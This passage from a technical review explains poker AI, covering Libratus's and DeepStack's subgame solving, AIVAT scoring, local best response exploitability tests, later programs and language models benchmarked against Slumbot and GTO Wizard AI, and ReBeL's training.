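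An abstraction can produce a poor strategy and still give good estimates of how much a player will win or lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a two-round version of hold'em in which one player loses about 37 mbb/g in equilibrium. They solved an abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size. Its strategy for that player would lose 112 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, but the player's estimated loss in the abstraction was 35 mbb/g. An upper bound on the opponent's winnings based on that strategy would be about three times the equilibrium value, while the estimate is off by only 2 mbb/g.

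Estimates can also be wrong, and Brown and Sandholm proved a bound on the damage. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, and suppose that every estimate is within Δ of what the hand could earn against σ*. If the program solves each subgame with the max-margin gadget and these estimates, then

exploitability ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ.

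They call this method Estimated-Maxmargin. The proof has three steps:

1. Against σ*, no opposing hand earns more than Δ above its estimate, so at least one strategy keeps every hand within that distance.
2. The max-margin gadget finds the strategy whose worst hand does best relative to its estimate. Its solution therefore also keeps every hand within Δ of its estimate.
3. Each estimate is itself at most Δ too high. No hand can therefore earn more than 2Δ above what it would earn against σ*, and reasoning backwards to the start of the game shows that the opponent's total gain is at most 2Δ.

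This bound does not grow with the number of opposing hands, unlike the bound by Burch and colleagues. The table shows how the estimates affect the solution in Coin Toss. The estimates are correct in the first row and off by 0.10 in the others.

| Estimate for heads | Estimate for tails | Player Two guesses heads | Exploitability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 25% | 0 | 0.20 |
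| 0.60 | −0.60 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When both estimates are too low by the same amount, the errors do no harm, because the max-margin gadget only compares the hands with one another. Errors in opposite directions do cause Player Two some loss, but it is much smaller than the bound.

The theorem does not fully cover Libratus. Its proof needs a solver that maximises the smallest margin, and Brown and Sandholm guarantee this only for subgames without abstraction, whereas Libratus leaves out most bet sizes. They also found that the re-solving gadget did far better than max-margin solving when they combined each with estimates. In their description of Libratus's solver, the opponent chooses between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff, as in the re-solving gadget. The theorem also does not limit the losses from mistakes on the first two rounds,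 because σ* keeps the blueprint's play before the subgames.

Safe solvers can also treat the estimates as more precise than they are. Suppose the estimates for two opposing hands are 1 and 10, and the program can choose between two strategies. The first holds the hands to 0.99 and 9.99. The second lets the weaker hand earn 1.01 but holds the stronger one to 0. A safe solver picks the first, because the second lets the weaker hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. But the estimates are never accurate to a hundredth, so the second strategy is almost certainly better.

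To avoid this problem, Brown and Sandholm replace each fixed estimate with a probability distribution around it. In the gadget game, the opponent then enters with the probability that a random draw from this distribution is lower than the value of entering. A hand whose value exceeds its estimate by 0.01 enters only slightly more often than if it matched the estimate, so the solver gains little by giving up 10 points elsewhere to prevent it.

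In the large two-round game with the best blueprint, solving with fixed estimates left an exploitability of 30 mbb/g, which was worse than the 19.5 of max-margin solving with strict upper bounds. Replacing the fixed estimates with distributions lowered it to 10.5. This change helped in every case except the small two-round game with the best blueprint, where exploitability rose by about 40%.

### Allowing for the opponent's earlier mistakes

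Strict safe solving also protects against hands that the opponent should not be holding. For example, a player should immediately fold a seven and a two of different suits, which is considered the worst starting hand in HUNL. If the opponent plays it anyway, a strict solver still prevents it from earning more than its stored value, which restricts what the program can do against the hands that the opponent is likely to have.

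Libratus raises the limit for such a hand by the amount the opponent lost by not taking a better action earlier, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Playing the hand remains a mistake for the opponent as long as it earns back no more than this amount. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes the idea as giving back what the opponent has lost through mistakes in the current game while remaining no worse than the blueprint.

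The poor blueprint for Coin Toss makes a good example. Against it, playing a head is worth 0 to Player One and selling it is worth 0.50, so anyone who plays a head gives away 50 cents. Player Two can therefore raise the limit for heads from 0 to 0.50. Playing a tail is worth 0.50 and selling it −0.50, so playing is no mistake and the limit for tails stays where it is. If Player Two guesses heads with probability q, the margins are now

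0.50 − (1 − 2q) = 2q − 0.50 for heads, and 0.50 − (2q − 1) = 1.50 − 2q for tails.

They are equal at q = 1/2. The table compares this with max-margin solving without the raise, and with accurate estimates of both values.

| Limits used with the max-margin gadget | Heads | Tails | Player Two guesses heads | Player One's average at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint values | 0 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
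| Blueprint values, raised for the mistake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Accurate estimates | 0.50 | −0.50 | 25% | 0 |

The higher limit lets Player Two stop worrying about heads, which Player One would do better to sell, and concentrate on tails. The equilibrium strategy also no longer breaks any limit. The solver still doesn't choose it, because the limit for tails reflects how badly the blueprint plays against tails, and correcting that limit requires a better estimate.

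The program must not give the same gift twice. Suppose that after Player One plays, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical subgames, and that under the blueprint playing a head is worth 0 in both. If Player Two re-solves only one of them, it can safely let a head earn 1 there, because that subgame comes up half the time and playing a head is then worth 0.50 on average, the same as selling. But if Player Two allows 1 in both subgames, playing a head is worth 1, and Player One will stop selling heads. A program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches is in effect re-solving all of them, so it should allow only 0.50 in each.

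The gift may also be smaller than expected. If Player Two would re-solve the game after a sale too, selling a coin that landed heads might be worth 0.25 instead of 0.50. For their strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm therefore count only alternatives that end the game immediately, such as folding, because later re-solving cannot change their value.

With these precautions, the raised limits made little difference in the experiments with small poker games. In the three-round game with the best blueprint, max-margin solving left an exploitability of 234.4 mbb/g, and adding safely divided gifts reduced it only to 233.5. Most subgames did not benefit from their share of a gift, while a few would have benefited from a much larger one. Multiplying the gifts by the number of possible public deals gave up part of the guarantee but reduced exploitability to 175.5. In one two-round game, a multiplier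 of about 1,000 worked best, but a multiplier of 100,000 was worse than using no gifts.

### A new solve after every bet

After its first solve, Libratus no longer rounds bets. Whenever the opponent bets, the program creates and solves a subgame that starts from the exact amount. As in DeepStack, the limit for each opposing hand is the value of that hand's best action in the previous solution. This rule already accounts for a mistake in the opponent's latest action, and gifts extend it to earlier mistakes.

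Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. The version that takes less computation starts after the opponent's bet. It can't use unsafe solving, because the old strategy doesn't include that bet and so has no information about which hands would make it. The version that takes more computation starts just before the bet, adds the new size to the opponent's options and solves everything from there. This makes unsafe solving possible, but the subgame is larger. If the unexpected bet is the first action of the game, the program has to solve the whole game again.

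To compare these methods with rounding, Brown and Sandholm used a two-round version of hold'em without card grouping. Players could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. Each time the opponent made that bet, the program either rounded it, using the same kind of formula as Claudico, or solved a new subgame.

| Response to the missing bet | Solve starts | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
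|---|---|---|
| Rounding | No solve | 1,465 |
| Re-solving gadget | After the bet | 150 |
| Max-margin with raised limits | Before the bet | 149 |
| Unsafe solving | Before the bet | 148 |
| Max-margin | After the bet | 122 |
| Max-margin with raised limits | After the bet | 119 |

With rounding, the program was almost twice as exploitable as a player who folds every hand, even though the missing bet size was halfway between two sizes in its strategy. Any kind of solving reduced this exploitability by about 90%. The choice of gadget mattered much less. Max-margin solving did better here than the re-solving gadget, but Brown and Sandholm found the reverse when they used estimates to refine grouped hands.

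The test conditions favoured solving. The test didn't group cards, so the estimates behind the limits were probably quite accurate, as Brown and Sandholm acknowledge. In HUNL, Libratus's original estimates come from a blueprint that does group turn and river hands. The test is strong evidence that a program should solve rather than round bets if it has time, but it doesn't show how exploitable Libratus's own responses are.

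Between games, Libratus raises or lowers all of its own bet sizes by a random percentage from 0 to 8, so a pot-sized bet into a pot of 1,000 chips could be anywhere from 920 to 1,080 chips. Because the percentage is random, the change counts as part of one mixed strategy. Sandholm and Brown (2017) report in *Science AMA Series* that Libratus bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, and could balance about ten sizes, while human players manage one or two.

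### Overnight additions

Libratus still rounds bets before the turn. Brown and Sandholm argue that solving during play would usually not help there, because the subgame would be so large that the solver would have to group hands, which the blueprint avoids in these rounds. They gave the blueprint many bet sizes for the first two rounds and let Libratus add more during the match.

Each night, Libratus selected three of the pre-flop bet sizes that its opponents had used that day and computed responses to them, much as it solves a subgame. Three was as many as it could typically solve to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. In the morning, it added the responses that had converged well enough, and used them whenever an opponent chose that size or one close to it. At this rate, it could add about 57 responses during a 20-day match.

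The opponents' bets influenced which responses Libratus computed, but it did not model how the opponents played. Learning programs in games have typically looked for weaknesses in an opponent's play, such as folding too often, and changed their strategy to profit from them. This makes the programs easier to exploit. Libratus computed responses that should hold up against anyone who makes the same bet. Sandholm and Brown say that it never looked at its opponents' cards, even when the players showed them at the end of a game, and that it ignored how long they took to act.

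Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation". The qualification fits the riskier kind of overnight response, which Libratus computed without a default bet size. Libratus played this response only if the opponent used the new size most of the time, which is a mild form of exploitation.

### Libratus and DeepStack compared

The 2017 paper says that DeepStack adopted a technique similar to nested solving after Brown and Sandholm's study, but their later paper on Libratus calls the two developments independent and concurrent. Both programs use the re-solving gadget, estimated limits and exact responses to unexpected bets. They differ mainly in what replaces the part of the game that is too large to solve during play. Libratus uses a detailed strategy for the early rounds, and DeepStack uses value networks.

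| | Libratus | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Blueprint for the whole game, about 6 million core hours | Value networks, over 1 million core hours |
| Where solving starts | On the turn, or earlier if no more bets are possible | At its first decision |
| Source of the opponent's limits | None for the first turn solve, then the latest solution, with allowance for earlier mistakes | Average self-play values from the previous solve |
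| Depth of each solve | End of the game | End of the betting round before the turn, end of the game from the turn on |
| Off-tree bets | Rounded before the turn unless added overnight, solved exactly from the turn on | Solved exactly in every round |
| Hardware during play | 50 supercomputer nodes per game | One graphics card |

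## What did the matches and exploitability tests show?

The theorems give no usable figure for how well DeepStack or Libratus plays HUNL, so the evidence has to come from play. A match measures how many chips a program wins from particular opponents. Nobody can calculate a program's exploitability in the full game, so researchers look for weaknesses and report the worst one they find.

### DeepStack's match

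The International Federation of Poker helped Moravčík and colleagues recruit 33 players from 17 countries who described themselves as professionals. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 games online within four weeks, between 7 November and 12 December 2016. They offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best players who finished. Players could have up to four games open at once.

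Eleven players finished, one of them after the deadline. The whole group played 44,852 games and lost to DeepStack by 492 mbb/g, almost ten times the margin that professionals consider sizable. The 95% confidence interval was ±220 mbb/g, narrow enough to show that DeepStack won, but the results for individual players were much less certain. The player who came first in the final ranking beat DeepStack by 515 mbb/g over 3,000 games, with a margin of error of 575.

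These margins are wide because the result of a single game depends mostly on luck. The match figures imply that the result of one game had a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, so it would take roughly 870,000 games to measure a win rate to within 50 mbb/g.

### How AIVAT removes luck

To learn more from the same games, Moravčík and colleagues scored the match with a method called AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool; Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). The method uses the odds of every card and the program's complete strategy, including what the program would have done with cards it did not hold. The match organisers know both. The method does not need the human's strategy.

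Kuhn poker is small enough to show the calculation. Suppose the program is Player One and plays the equilibrium in which it bets every king and a third of its jacks. The human holds a queen, the program bets, and the human calls. The program turns over a jack and loses two chips. AIVAT scores the game in three steps:

1. Average over the cards the program might have held. The human could not see the program's card and would have called a king too. After a bet, the program has a jack 25% of the time and a king 75% of the time, so the average result is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 2 = +1.
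2. Correct for the program's action. When the human has a queen, the program bets in two games out of three. Betting is worth +1 to the program on average and checking −1, so the situation before the bet was worth 1/3. The bet was good news by 2/3 of a chip, which AIVAT subtracts.
3. Correct for the human's card. The whole game is worth −1/18 to the program, but 1/3 if the human is dealt a queen. AIVAT subtracts the difference, 7/18.

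The result is 1 − 2/3 − 7/18 = −1/18, exactly the value of the game. The table compares this game with two others.

| What happened | Chips won by the program | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | AIVAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human calls with a queen, program has a jack | −2 | +1.00 | −0.67 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| Human calls with a queen, program has a king | +2 | +1.00 | −0.67 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
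| Human folds a king, program has a jack | +1 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1.44 | +2.94 |

The scoring removes luck and keeps the effect of the human's decisions, so the first two games, which differ only in the program's card, get the same score. In the third, the human folded and lost one chip when calling would have won two, so the score is three chips above the value of the game.

The example uses exact values for each situation. In HUNL the values have to be estimated, but bad estimates only remove less of the luck. They don't favour either side, because each correction averages zero whatever values are used. Burch and colleagues proved that the score is right on average, so players can't improve their score by adapting to the method. With rough values from an abstraction of only 8 million information sets, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation in HUNL by 68%, so a tenth of the games gives the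 same certainty. Moravčík and colleagues used DeepStack's own value function for the estimates and report a reduction of 85%.

AIVAT has since become a standard tool. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists AIVAT's landmark uses as the tests of DeepStack and Pluribus and several computer poker competitions.

By this measure, DeepStack won 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Without AIVAT, an interval that narrow would have required about 30 times as many games. The eleven players who finished lost 394 mbb/g on average, and ten of them lost by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh, who ranked first, won 515 mbb/g before the AIVAT adjustment and lost an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/g after it.

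Part of DeepStack's margin reflects how badly some of its opponents played. Two of the eleven players who finished lost about 1,000 mbb/g, significantly more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The 22 players who dropped out had been losing about 740 on average.

### Libratus's match

Libratus played at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, where Claudico had lost less than two years earlier. Over 20 days in January 2017, four HUNL specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 games against it. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so they had a reason to take every game seriously.

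Libratus won by 147 mbb/g and beat each of its four human opponents individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning two evenly matched sides would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 such matches. The corresponding 95% interval is very roughly 70 to 225 mbb/g. The calculation treats the games as independent, but they were not quite independent because both the humans and Libratus adapted during the match. Brown and Sandholm offer the p-value only as a guide to the role of luck, and consider the victory unambiguous regardless.

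Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred games. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Spice (2017), *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, incorrectly gives the margin as 14.7 per game.

The match doesn't show which part of Libratus was responsible for the win, so Brown and Sandholm tested four versions of it against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion. The margins are 95% intervals.

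| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested subgame solving, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knows | +59 ± 28 |
| Nested subgame solving as in the match against humans | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than the old champion. Subgame solving added about 70 mbb/g to it. Compared with a version of the blueprint that drops rare actions, the gain is about 40, with a margin of error of 35, so it is probably real but could be small. Many rare actions remain only because the blueprint has not fully converged, and dropping them tends to help against programs that don't adapt. It also makes the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable, and the full Libratus did not do this in the last two rounds.

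Baby Tartanian8 rounds bets that are not among its preset sizes, so an opponent could beat it just by choosing awkward sizes. In the third version, Libratus used only those preset sizes and won almost as much, so the improvement came mainly from better play within the same set of bets. None of the four versions tested the overnight additions separately, and their contribution to the win over the humans remains unknown.

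### Local best response

The standard search for weaknesses in HUNL programs is local best response, which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It is itself a poker player, but one with access to the strategy of the program it plays against. In each game it does the following:

1. It starts with a uniform range for the program, leaving out hands that contain its own cards.
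2. Whenever the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program takes this action with it. This gives the program's exact range.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning against that range if nobody bets again. This determines what a call is worth.
4. For each bet size on a fixed list, it looks up how often the program would fold. It then calculates its chance of winning against the hands that would not fold.
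5. It takes the action with the highest value, and folds if none is worth more than zero.

With a pot of P chips and no bet to call, a bet of b is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b),

where f is the probability that the program folds and w the chance of winning if it does not. Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips and local best response would win 40% of showdowns, so that checking is worth 400. It considers a bet of 1,000, after which it would win 20% of the time against the hands that call. If the program folds half of its hands, the bet is worth 500 − 200 = 300, and checking is better. If the program folds 70% of them, the bet is worth 700 − 120 = 580. In this way local best response takes advantage of a program that folds too often, and it can also find hands on which the program calls too often.

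Since it plays by the rules of poker, it can never win more on average than the best possible opponent. Its average winnings against a program are therefore a lower bound on that program's exploitability. The table shows how much it won per game from DeepStack and from three programs that play a precomputed strategy from an abstraction.

| Program | Local best response may only fold or call | Its best result with any set of actions |
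|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 ± 56 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 ± 47 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |

The three abstraction-based programs were among the strongest of their time, but all were far more exploitable than a player who always folds. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, within 17 mbb/g of the winner.

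Local best response can win this much without unusual bets. Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, bets outside the program's abstraction brought no further gain, so Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the loss to how the program groups cards. The method did best when it only checked and called in the first two rounds. When it could bet early, it often made the program fold before the pot was large enough for an expensive mistake.

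Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response against DeepStack with four sets of actions, and local best response lost between 383 and 775 mbb/g. It lost 602 mbb/g with the set that concentrated its bets on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its value networks.

### What a failed attack proves

Local best response failed to exploit DeepStack, but its losses don't show that DeepStack is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling themselves tested the method on a program that doesn't group cards and makes only pot-sized and all-in bets. Using the same bets, local best response lost 536 mbb/g to this program. A full best response, which plans several moves ahead and which they could calculate within this restricted game, won 90 mbb/g. Local best response can therefore miss the true figure by more than 600 mbb/g and get its sign wrong.

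When Lisý and Bowling let local best response use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g from the same program, whose weakness was rounding bets. DeepStack doesn't round bets, and the 56 sizes did not help against it. The tests are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the two main flaws of the older programs, coarse card groups and rounded bets. Local best response could still miss an error in the value networks that an opponent can exploit only through several well-planned bets, because it assumes that the betting is about to end.

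Match results are an even poorer guide to exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player and one who almost always chooses rock would tie on average, even though the rock player is much easier to exploit. A large win isn't good evidence of low exploitability either, since the rock player would win heavily against someone who often chooses scissors.

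Slumbot narrowly beat Act1, but local best response won considerably more from Slumbot than from Act1. In limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability, Moravčík and colleagues report no discernible relationship between a program's exploitability and its results against other programs.

Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, but Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable. They could not test it, but its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

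### Where the two teams disagreed

Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's human opponents were professionals but not specialists in HUNL, and that nobody had shown that the program could beat the best earlier ones. Spice put the first point more strongly, writing that DeepStack had "yet to be tested against top professional players".

The match data partly support this. Some of the players lost more than they would have by folding every hand, and players had little money at stake unless they expected to finish in the top three. But not all of them were weak. The six best finishers lost 154 mbb/g on average, close to the 147 mbb/g that Libratus won from the specialists. This comparison is rough, because picking the best players after the event also picks the luckier ones, and each of their scores has a margin of error of about 100 mbb/g even with AIVAT.

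DeepStack's developers regard low exploitability as the main goal, and they tested it with local best response because they considered matches uninformative. They also noted that DeepStack re-solves at every decision, while Libratus re-solves only near the end of the game and relies on an abstraction before that. A specialist attacking Libratus could look for gaps between its pre-flop bet sizes, and Brown and Sandholm included the overnight additions because they took this possibility seriously.

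Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in smaller versions of poker, and they report no test of Libratus itself with local best response. Such a test is possible in principle. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing a program that solves subgames during play takes about as much computation as playing the games n + 1 times, where n is the number of bets to consider. The test doesn't need a separate solve for each hand. Even so, it would have taken a lot of computation for Libratus, which needed 50 supercomputer nodes per game.

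The evidence that Libratus could beat the best humans is stronger than the evidence for DeepStack. Libratus's four opponents were specialists who played about 30,000 games each and had 20 days to find a weakness, and they failed. Their failure is also some evidence that Libratus was hard to exploit, since motivated experts can attack more inventively than a fixed formula, even though they could not see the program's strategy. DeepStack's tests are more statistically precise and examine its strategy directly, but they use a simple method. Neither team published a match between the two programs, and such a match would not have settled which was less exploitable.

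### DeepStack rebuilt

No one tested the claim that DeepStack had not beaten a top program until 2020, when Zarick and colleagues rebuilt it and played it against Slumbot. The rebuilt program lost by 63 mbb/g, with a standard error of 40. The test was independent of DeepStack's developers, but not of the dispute, because one of the paper's four authors, Noam Brown, had built Libratus with Sandholm.

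To check that their copy of DeepStack was faithful, Zarick and colleagues compared its play with the published records of DeepStack's games. They looked only at the first action of a game, before an opponent had acted, because many of the humans in the match played far from any established strategy. The copy and the original chose similar actions with similar hands. The copy also did about as well as the original against local best response. When local best response could only fold or call, it lost 536 ± 68 mbb/g to the copy and 428 mbb/g to DeepStack.

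Local best response wins thousands from Slumbot and loses hundreds to the rebuilt DeepStack, but Slumbot probably beats the rebuilt DeepStack head to head. A program like Slumbot plays a fixed strategy and doesn't search for weaknesses, but it can still do well against a less exploitable program just by making fewer of the mistakes that lose chips in ordinary play.

The 95% interval for this result runs from a loss of about 140 to a win of about 15, and the copy used a different method on the turn. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that DeepStack as published would have beaten Slumbot by a wide margin, so Brown and Sandholm's doubts on this point seem justified. The weakness was in DeepStack's networks, speed and bet sizes, not in continual re-solving. Supremus, the improved version with the same basic design, beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, and local best response did worse against Supremus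 than against DeepStack.

### HUNL in 2026

The annual computer poker competition ended in 2018. Its last winner, Slumbot, has been available online to researchers since 2021 and has become the usual benchmark. ReBeL, a later program built on similar ideas, was also tested against it. The table lists programs that have played Slumbot and whether they solve subgames during play. The margins in the first three rows are one standard error.

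| Program | Year of the result | Solves during play | Result against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt DeepStack | 2020 | Yes | −63 ± 40 |
| Supremus | 2020 | Yes | +176 ± 44 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | Yes | +194 ± 41 |
| Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization | 2026 | No | +33 ± 19 |
| Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization | 2026 | No | +13.5 ± 36.7 |

The results are not strictly comparable, since Slumbot has improved over the years. But the strongest results all come from programs that compute their strategy for the position they have reached.

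GTO Wizard AI is a commercial program from a company that sells poker training software. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe it in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* as a combination of equilibrium-finding algorithms and deep learning, trained on hundreds of millions of games against itself. They call it superhuman and the strongest poker program in existence, citing its win over Slumbot in a 150,000-game match that the company ran itself. They report no match against human specialists. They state that the program's exploitability is close to zero but give no measurement.

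The company now lets anyone test a program against GTO Wizard AI and scores the games with AIVAT. Provost and colleagues tested language models this way, over 5,000 games each and without tools. The best in March 2026, GPT-5.3 with its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/g. GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible. Even GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of games, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

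*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) roughly halved such losses by giving the language models rules written by experienced players. For each decision, ordinary code classifies the hand, the public cards and the betting so far, then selects the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions. The language model picks one of those actions.

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g, ± one standard error) |
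|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the rules | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules | 80 ± 29 |
| The rules alone, with no language model | 132 ± 19 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 132 ± 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 204 ± 44 |
| Slumbot, in the 2022 match | 194 ± 41 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their players outperform Slumbot, but acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. A player that loses less than Slumbot to GTO Wizard AI would not necessarily beat Slumbot, and GTO Wizard AI does not try to exploit its opponents.

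Provost and colleagues point out that a near-equilibrium opponent gains from actions that are wrong in themselves, but not from a sound action that a player chooses too often. Language models tend to pick one action for each hand where an equilibrium strategy would mix several, so Provost and colleagues suspect that these models are highly exploitable. GPT-5.5's loss of 57 mbb/g therefore reflects its play against an opponent that does not adapt, and one that does might win far more.

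Short tests of language models can also mislead simply because of luck. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results from 100 games per model against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small model, won 1.5 big blinds per game, and GPT-5 lost 0.7. If single games varied as much as in DeepStack's match, luck alone would move a 100-game result by about 2.4 big blinds per game in either direction.

The programs in the last two rows of the Slumbot table go back to playing without search. Each is a neural network trained on games against itself that chooses its actions directly. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify a reason such training is noisy in games like poker. Good players randomize their actions, so the result of a training game depends partly on random choices made later in it, even if the program's estimates of each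 situation are perfect. Their method replaces the actions that occurred with an average over all the actions the players could have taken, much as AIVAT does when it scores a match. The resulting program won 33 ± 19 mbb/g from Slumbot over a million games.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, also removed the fixed list of bet sizes. Their network learns the centres and widths of several bell curves and draws each bet from one of them. After four days of training on a single graphics card, it broke even against Slumbot over 900,000 games. Lisý had worked on DeepStack and Sandholm on Libratus, but they left out subgame solving because they wanted to test the training method, not build the strongest possible player.

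Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g to this network, several times what it lost to DeepStack. A heavier loss doesn't necessarily mean lower exploitability. The network only ties with Slumbot, and Kubíček and colleagues don't claim that it is much closer to equilibrium than DeepStack. No one has yet found a method that can measure how exploitable any of these programs is in the full game.

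## Does the method work beyond poker?

The proof that continual re-solving is sound covers every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but parts of DeepStack and Libratus were built specifically for poker. DeepStack grouped hands by their chances of winning, and its networks learned from random ranges and pot sizes drawn from distributions its developers designed. Brown and colleagues compare this training to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, because most of the situations would never come up in play. Libratus started from a blueprint strategy computed for a simplified version of poker.

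Both programs also benefited from the rules of hold'em. After the private cards are dealt, every new card and every action is public, both players always know whose turn it is, and each player can hold at most 1,326 hands. Šustr and colleagues give examples of games that lack these properties. In blind chess, a player may learn that they have lost a piece but not which piece took it. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, a player knows that it is their turn but not how many illegal moves the opponent tried first.

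### Sampling lines of play

Šustr and colleagues adapted continual re-solving to games where a player may be unable to count the opponent's moves. Such a player may not be able to tell a position from a later one in the same line of play. One difficulty is that the re-solving gadget gives the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame, and in these games it isn't obvious where the subgame starts. Their general gadget offers the choice only at the earliest position in each group that looks the same to the opponent.

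Their program, Monte Carlo continual re-solving, also uses no value network. It solves each subgame to the end of the game, but each iteration follows a single random line of play and updates the regrets along it. To keep its estimates correct on average, the program gives more weight to lines it was unlikely to sample. In 90% of the iterations, the line passes through a position that fits what the player knows. Šustr and colleagues proved that, with high probability, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples.

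Šustr and colleagues tested their program in Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, a simple form of poker and phantom tic-tac-toe, with 0.1 to 1 second per move. In every game except the small version of Liar's Dice, it did worse than information-set Monte Carlo tree search, a method that was adapted from games like Go and offers no guarantee. Earlier work had found that method highly exploitable outside poker, so they think their program merely failed to find the strategies that would exploit it.

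In phantom tic-tac-toe, the program also did worse than a plain sampler that starts every line from the beginning of the game. The only public information in that game is the number of moves so far, so each re-solve has to cover every position that could have arisen after that many moves.

### Learning from self-play

ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which Brown and colleagues built at Facebook in 2020, gets its training examples by playing against itself. A training game repeats three steps until it reaches the end:

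1. Starting from a public belief state, the program solves a depth-limited subgame with T iterations of CFR. It takes the values at the depth limit from its current network.
2. It stores each hand's average value at the start of the subgame as a training example.
3. It picks one of the T iterations at random and follows that iteration's strategies to a public belief state at the depth limit, where the next solve begins.

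Because the iteration is random, the network trains on ranges from the middle of a solve, which it will later have to evaluate. One player also occasionally tries random actions, so that training includes situations that good play avoids. Brown and colleagues proved that, with an idealised network that memorises the latest value of each state, the error is at most C/√T for any state that could come up in play, where C is a constant that depends on the game.

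ReBeL's network takes the probability of every hand as input, without grouping hands into clusters. ReBeL still uses some poker knowledge, since it considers at most nine actions at each decision, based on typical bet sizes. If an opponent makes a bet that isn't among them, ReBeL adds it to the subgame, as Libratus does.

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in a version of hold'em in which both players check or call through the first two rounds. ReBeL did as well as a strategy computed with about 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network of the same kind trained on random public belief states learned nothing useful. DeepStack had trained successfully on random states, but with the help of hand clusters and a specially designed generator of ranges.

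### Safe play without a gadget

During a match, the opponent's strategy is unknown, so ReBeL cannot calculate the true public belief state. As in training, it solves a subgame, picks an iteration at random and calculates beliefs as if both players had followed that iteration's strategies. It uses no gadget and stores no limits for the opposing hands.

The Kuhn poker example from the discussion of DeepStack's network shows why this can be safe. Player One was learning there how often to bluff with a jack. The table adds Player Two's best reply with a queen in each iteration.

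| Iteration | Jacks that Player One bets | Share of jacks among the bets | Best reply with a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | Call |
| 2 | None | 0% | Fold |
| 3 | None | 0% | Fold |
| 4 | 1/2 | 33% | Call |
| 5 | None | 0% | Fold |

If Player Two picks one of these iterations at random and plays the best reply to it, a queen calls 40% of the time, close to the equilibrium frequency of one third. An unsafe solver would start from Player One's average strategy, which bets a fifth of the jacks. Jacks would then make up 17% of the bets, so Player Two would always fold a queen, and Player One could bluff with every jack.

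In each iteration, Player Two plays the best reply to Player One's current strategy, so Player One earns no more than the value of the game. CFR also keeps Player One's average regret small, which means that no fixed strategy would have earned much more against the same series of replies. If Player Two picks an iteration at random and plays its reply, the result is equivalent to playing the average of these replies, so no strategy can earn much more than the value of the game against it. The reply from any one iteration may be highly exploitable, but the opponent doesn't know which iteration the program drew.

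Brown and colleagues state the result for a network whose error is at most δ. With T iterations of CFR in each subgame, ReBeL plays an ε-equilibrium with

ε = δC₁ + δC₂/√T,

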